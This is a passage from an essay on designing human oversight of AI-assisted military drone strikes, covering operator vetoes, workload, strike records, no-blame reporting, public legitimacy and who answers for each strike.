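An operator's veto must stop the strike without damaging her career. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI (2026)* proposes that authorised staff be able to reject software's output without disrupting their work, and that ambiguous or serious cases go automatically to a more senior reviewer. No experimental results support the proposal. A senior reviewer could relieve an operator of a decision she cannot make, but the review would take time and the reviewer might press her to approve.

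Protecting operators from all blame for wrongful vetoes would make them more cautious. In the earlier model of praise and blame, the operator would start vetoing strikes at an 11% chance of civilians instead of 27%. Some of the extra vetoes would spare civilians, and others would let real threats escape. It would be better to protect only vetoes based on honest doubts, so that an operator who refuses strikes to finish her shift early is still held accountable.

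Paperwork can discourage vetoes as effectively as a reprimand. Sterz and colleagues point out that if people must file a report after overriding a system, they may not override it when they lack a good explanation. An operator may feel uneasy about a vehicle without being able to say why. If a veto requires a written explanation and an approval requires only a click, approving is easier. A military could require the same short explanation for both, which would add a few seconds to every strike.

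### Limits on workload

Suppose software proposes 60 vehicles an hour and a careful check takes five minutes. Checking them all would keep five operators busy without a break. Two operators would have to spend only two minutes on each vehicle or let the queue grow. A workload limit forces the commander to add staff, propose fewer strikes or openly accept shorter checks.

Too little work also causes problems. Sterz and colleagues note that a job can be so dull that a normal person cannot stay attentive, and that people with badly designed jobs may override correct outputs just to feel needed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI (2025)*, which draws on design workshops, recommends giving overseers stimulating tasks and autonomy. Mackworth's experiments also suggest avoiding long, uninterrupted watches. British air traffic controllers normally get at least 30 minutes of breaks for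 every two hours of duty, which is a useful precedent, though drone crews may need a different schedule.

Software could also reduce the workload by sending operators only the cases it classifies with low confidence. Operators would have more time for each case but would never see high-confidence mistakes, such as a minibus labeled a truck with 99% certainty. Adding a random sample of high-confidence cases could reveal some of these mistakes, but it would not protect people in vehicles outside the sample.

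### Records of what the operator saw

A fair investigation needs the video as it appeared on the operator's screen, with the same blur and delay. The record should also include the software's version, the label it assigned, any warnings from analysts, and the times at which the operator sent each command and the weapon received it. Investigators could then tell an operator who did nothing from one whose veto arrived too late.

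After the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, the ship's data showed the aircraft had been climbing, although crew members had reported it was descending. A recording can also support praise, for instance by showing that an operator zoomed in on the bicycle on the roof before she vetoed the strike.

Hindsight can make a recording misleading. A reviewer who knows that a child died will search the video for the child. A reviewer of the Kabul strike could do this, but the crew did not. At least one reviewer should therefore watch the video before learning the outcome and write down what the operator could reasonably have noticed.

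Detailed records take up storage and transmission capacity and might make operators nervous, and an enemy who obtained them could learn how the weapon works. Lee and colleagues warn against demanding that algorithms be completely transparent while tolerating unclear human decisions. Recording operators' reasons for their decisions would help avoid this double standard. A commander who controls the records might still withhold those that embarrass him, so an independent body should keep a copy.

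### Reviews of vetoes as well as strikes

If a military investigates only civilian deaths, it will miss the careless operator whose strike happened to hit enemy fighters and the careful one whose veto saved a family. Reviewing a random sample of strikes and vetoes would give both operators some chance of receiving the blame or praise they deserve. Reviewers should ask whether the operator checked what she could in the time she had, which they can often judge without knowing whether the target was in fact civilian.

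The military could check whether a veto was correct by having an aircraft follow the vehicle afterward. An aircraft that spends an hour following one vehicle cannot watch another road, so the military could check only some vetoes this way.

Test cases require fewer resources. Airport security software can insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags and record whether screeners notice them. Inserting fake targets into a live strike system would be dangerous, but crews could use a simulator to judge recordings of vehicles whose occupants the military has already identified. Sterz and colleagues cite research suggesting that training with a system's errors can help people recognise them later. However, operators may be more careful when they know they are being tested.

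Commanders should avoid setting performance targets for the number of vetoes. A crew with few vetoes may be careless, or it may have received unusually good intelligence.

### Reporting without punishment

In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes to a system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. NASA removes their names, and the regulator normally does not fine or suspend a pilot for an unintentional violation reported within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

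A similar system for drone crews would therefore mainly collect near misses. An operator might report that she almost approved a strike on a minibus, or that she approved ten vehicles without reading their labels. The military could warn other crews about the software before anyone died.

Some evidence from hospitals suggests that fear affects reporting. In a 1996 study, Amy Edmondson found that better-led nursing teams had more recorded medication errors, apparently because nurses were more willing to report them. The finding may not fully apply to military crews, because nursing does not normally involve intentional harm and nurses' mistakes rarely raise questions of war crimes. It still suggests that a military should not treat a fall in reports as proof that its crews are making fewer mistakes.

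A military cannot promise immunity for deaths that may involve a war crime, because states must investigate them. But it could let safety investigators study the software while a separate inquiry considers discipline, and it could treat operators more leniently if they report promptly and honestly. A few careless operators might then escape the punishment they deserve, and relatives might reasonably suspect a cover-up. These protections should therefore exclude operators who act recklessly or conceal what happened.

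### Legitimacy for civilians, operators and the public

Oversight is legitimate if the people it affects have good reason to accept it, whether or not they actually do, since they may not know how it works.

Civilians on the road did not choose the operator, cannot vote for her government and may never learn that she was watching. Her approval of a strike does them no good in itself. They have more reason to accept a system that makes fewer deadly mistakes, lets relatives submit evidence, and tells them afterwards what happened and who was responsible. An independent investigation and compensation would matter more to most of them than whether a human operator was in the loop.

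Operators should know before a shift what they will have to answer for. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI (2026)* proposes that an interface always show how the person and the system share control and responsibility, though it notes that no empirical studies have yet derived such requirements. A strike screen could count down to the last moment when a veto will work. But displaying "you are responsible" does not make an operator responsible if her veto has no effect.

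The public may care about human control for reasons other than accuracy. Verdiesen and colleagues asked people to rate, from 0 to 100, how much the drone in the convoy story respected human dignity. The drone killed five children in every version, so low scores are unsurprising. Dutch defence staff gave the human-operated version an average of 36, compared with 28 and 24 for the autonomous versions. Civilians rated the versions about equally on dignity and trust, but supported the human-operated drone more. Both groups were more anxious about the autonomous drones.

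People may therefore find a human operator reassuring even if she has only four seconds and a blurred image. *Beyond Killer Robots (2026)*, a study of attitudes in nine countries, warns that time pressure can make military oversight more formal than meaningful. To help the public judge how meaningful its oversight is, a military could publish how long its operators usually have to review a strike, how often they veto one and how well they do on test cases. These figures need not identify any target, though very detailed ones might help an enemy.

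### Who should answer for each strike

Asaro's requirement of a human decision shortly before each attack has a practical advantage because a person who is watching may see something a commander could not have foreseen that morning, such as soldiers surrendering or a school bus entering the road. A moral argument also supports the requirement. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, cite a warning in an old IBM training manual that computers must not make management decisions because nobody can hold them accountable. That reason seems to apply at least as strongly to decisions to kill.

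A person who cannot understand or stop the strike provides little oversight. Sterz and colleagues cite critics who fear that human oversight merely makes imperfect systems look acceptable. An operator with an ineffective veto can also draw attention away from the designer who knew about the fault and the commander who set the deadline. One critic, Ben Green, wants institutions to show that people can oversee a system before they rely on it. That seems right, because the military that wants to use the weapon should bear the burden, not the operator who later has to explain what went wrong. But removing the operator would not make the designer or commander answer for the strike. The military would also have to name the person who authorised the system and keep evidence of what that person knew.

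A more accurate machine could weaken the case for checking every strike. Suppose software proposes 1,000 strikes on vehicles, and 20 of them are mistakes that would hit civilians. The operator catches half of the mistakes but wrongly vetoes 5% of the lawful strikes, so she spares civilians in 10 vehicles and lets 49 lawful targets go. If better software makes only two mistakes, she spares civilians in one vehicle and lets about 50 lawful targets go. Her check may lead to more deaths than it prevents if the targets are rockets about to hit a city, but it may still be worth keeping if they are minor supply trucks.

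The example assumes that everyone knows the error rates. Software that did well in tests may do worse when an enemy starts hiding soldiers in minibuses, and it can repeat the same mistake across hundreds of vehicles before anyone notices. A lower error rate may also encourage a military to attack more often. A force that hits civilians in 2% of 100 strikes does so twice, while one that hits them in 0.5% of 1,000 strikes does so five times. Greater accuracy can justify fewer individual checks, but only with reliable evidence from similar conditions, strict limits on where the weapon operates and continued review of its mistakes.

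Someone should answer for every strike, but it need not always be the operator. She should answer for what she could see, understand and stop. The commander should answer for using the weapon in that place and for the time and information the operator had, and the manufacturer for faults it concealed or should have found. If an operator has four seconds to decide and sees only a label, it would be more accurate to record that the commander approved the strike when switching the system on.
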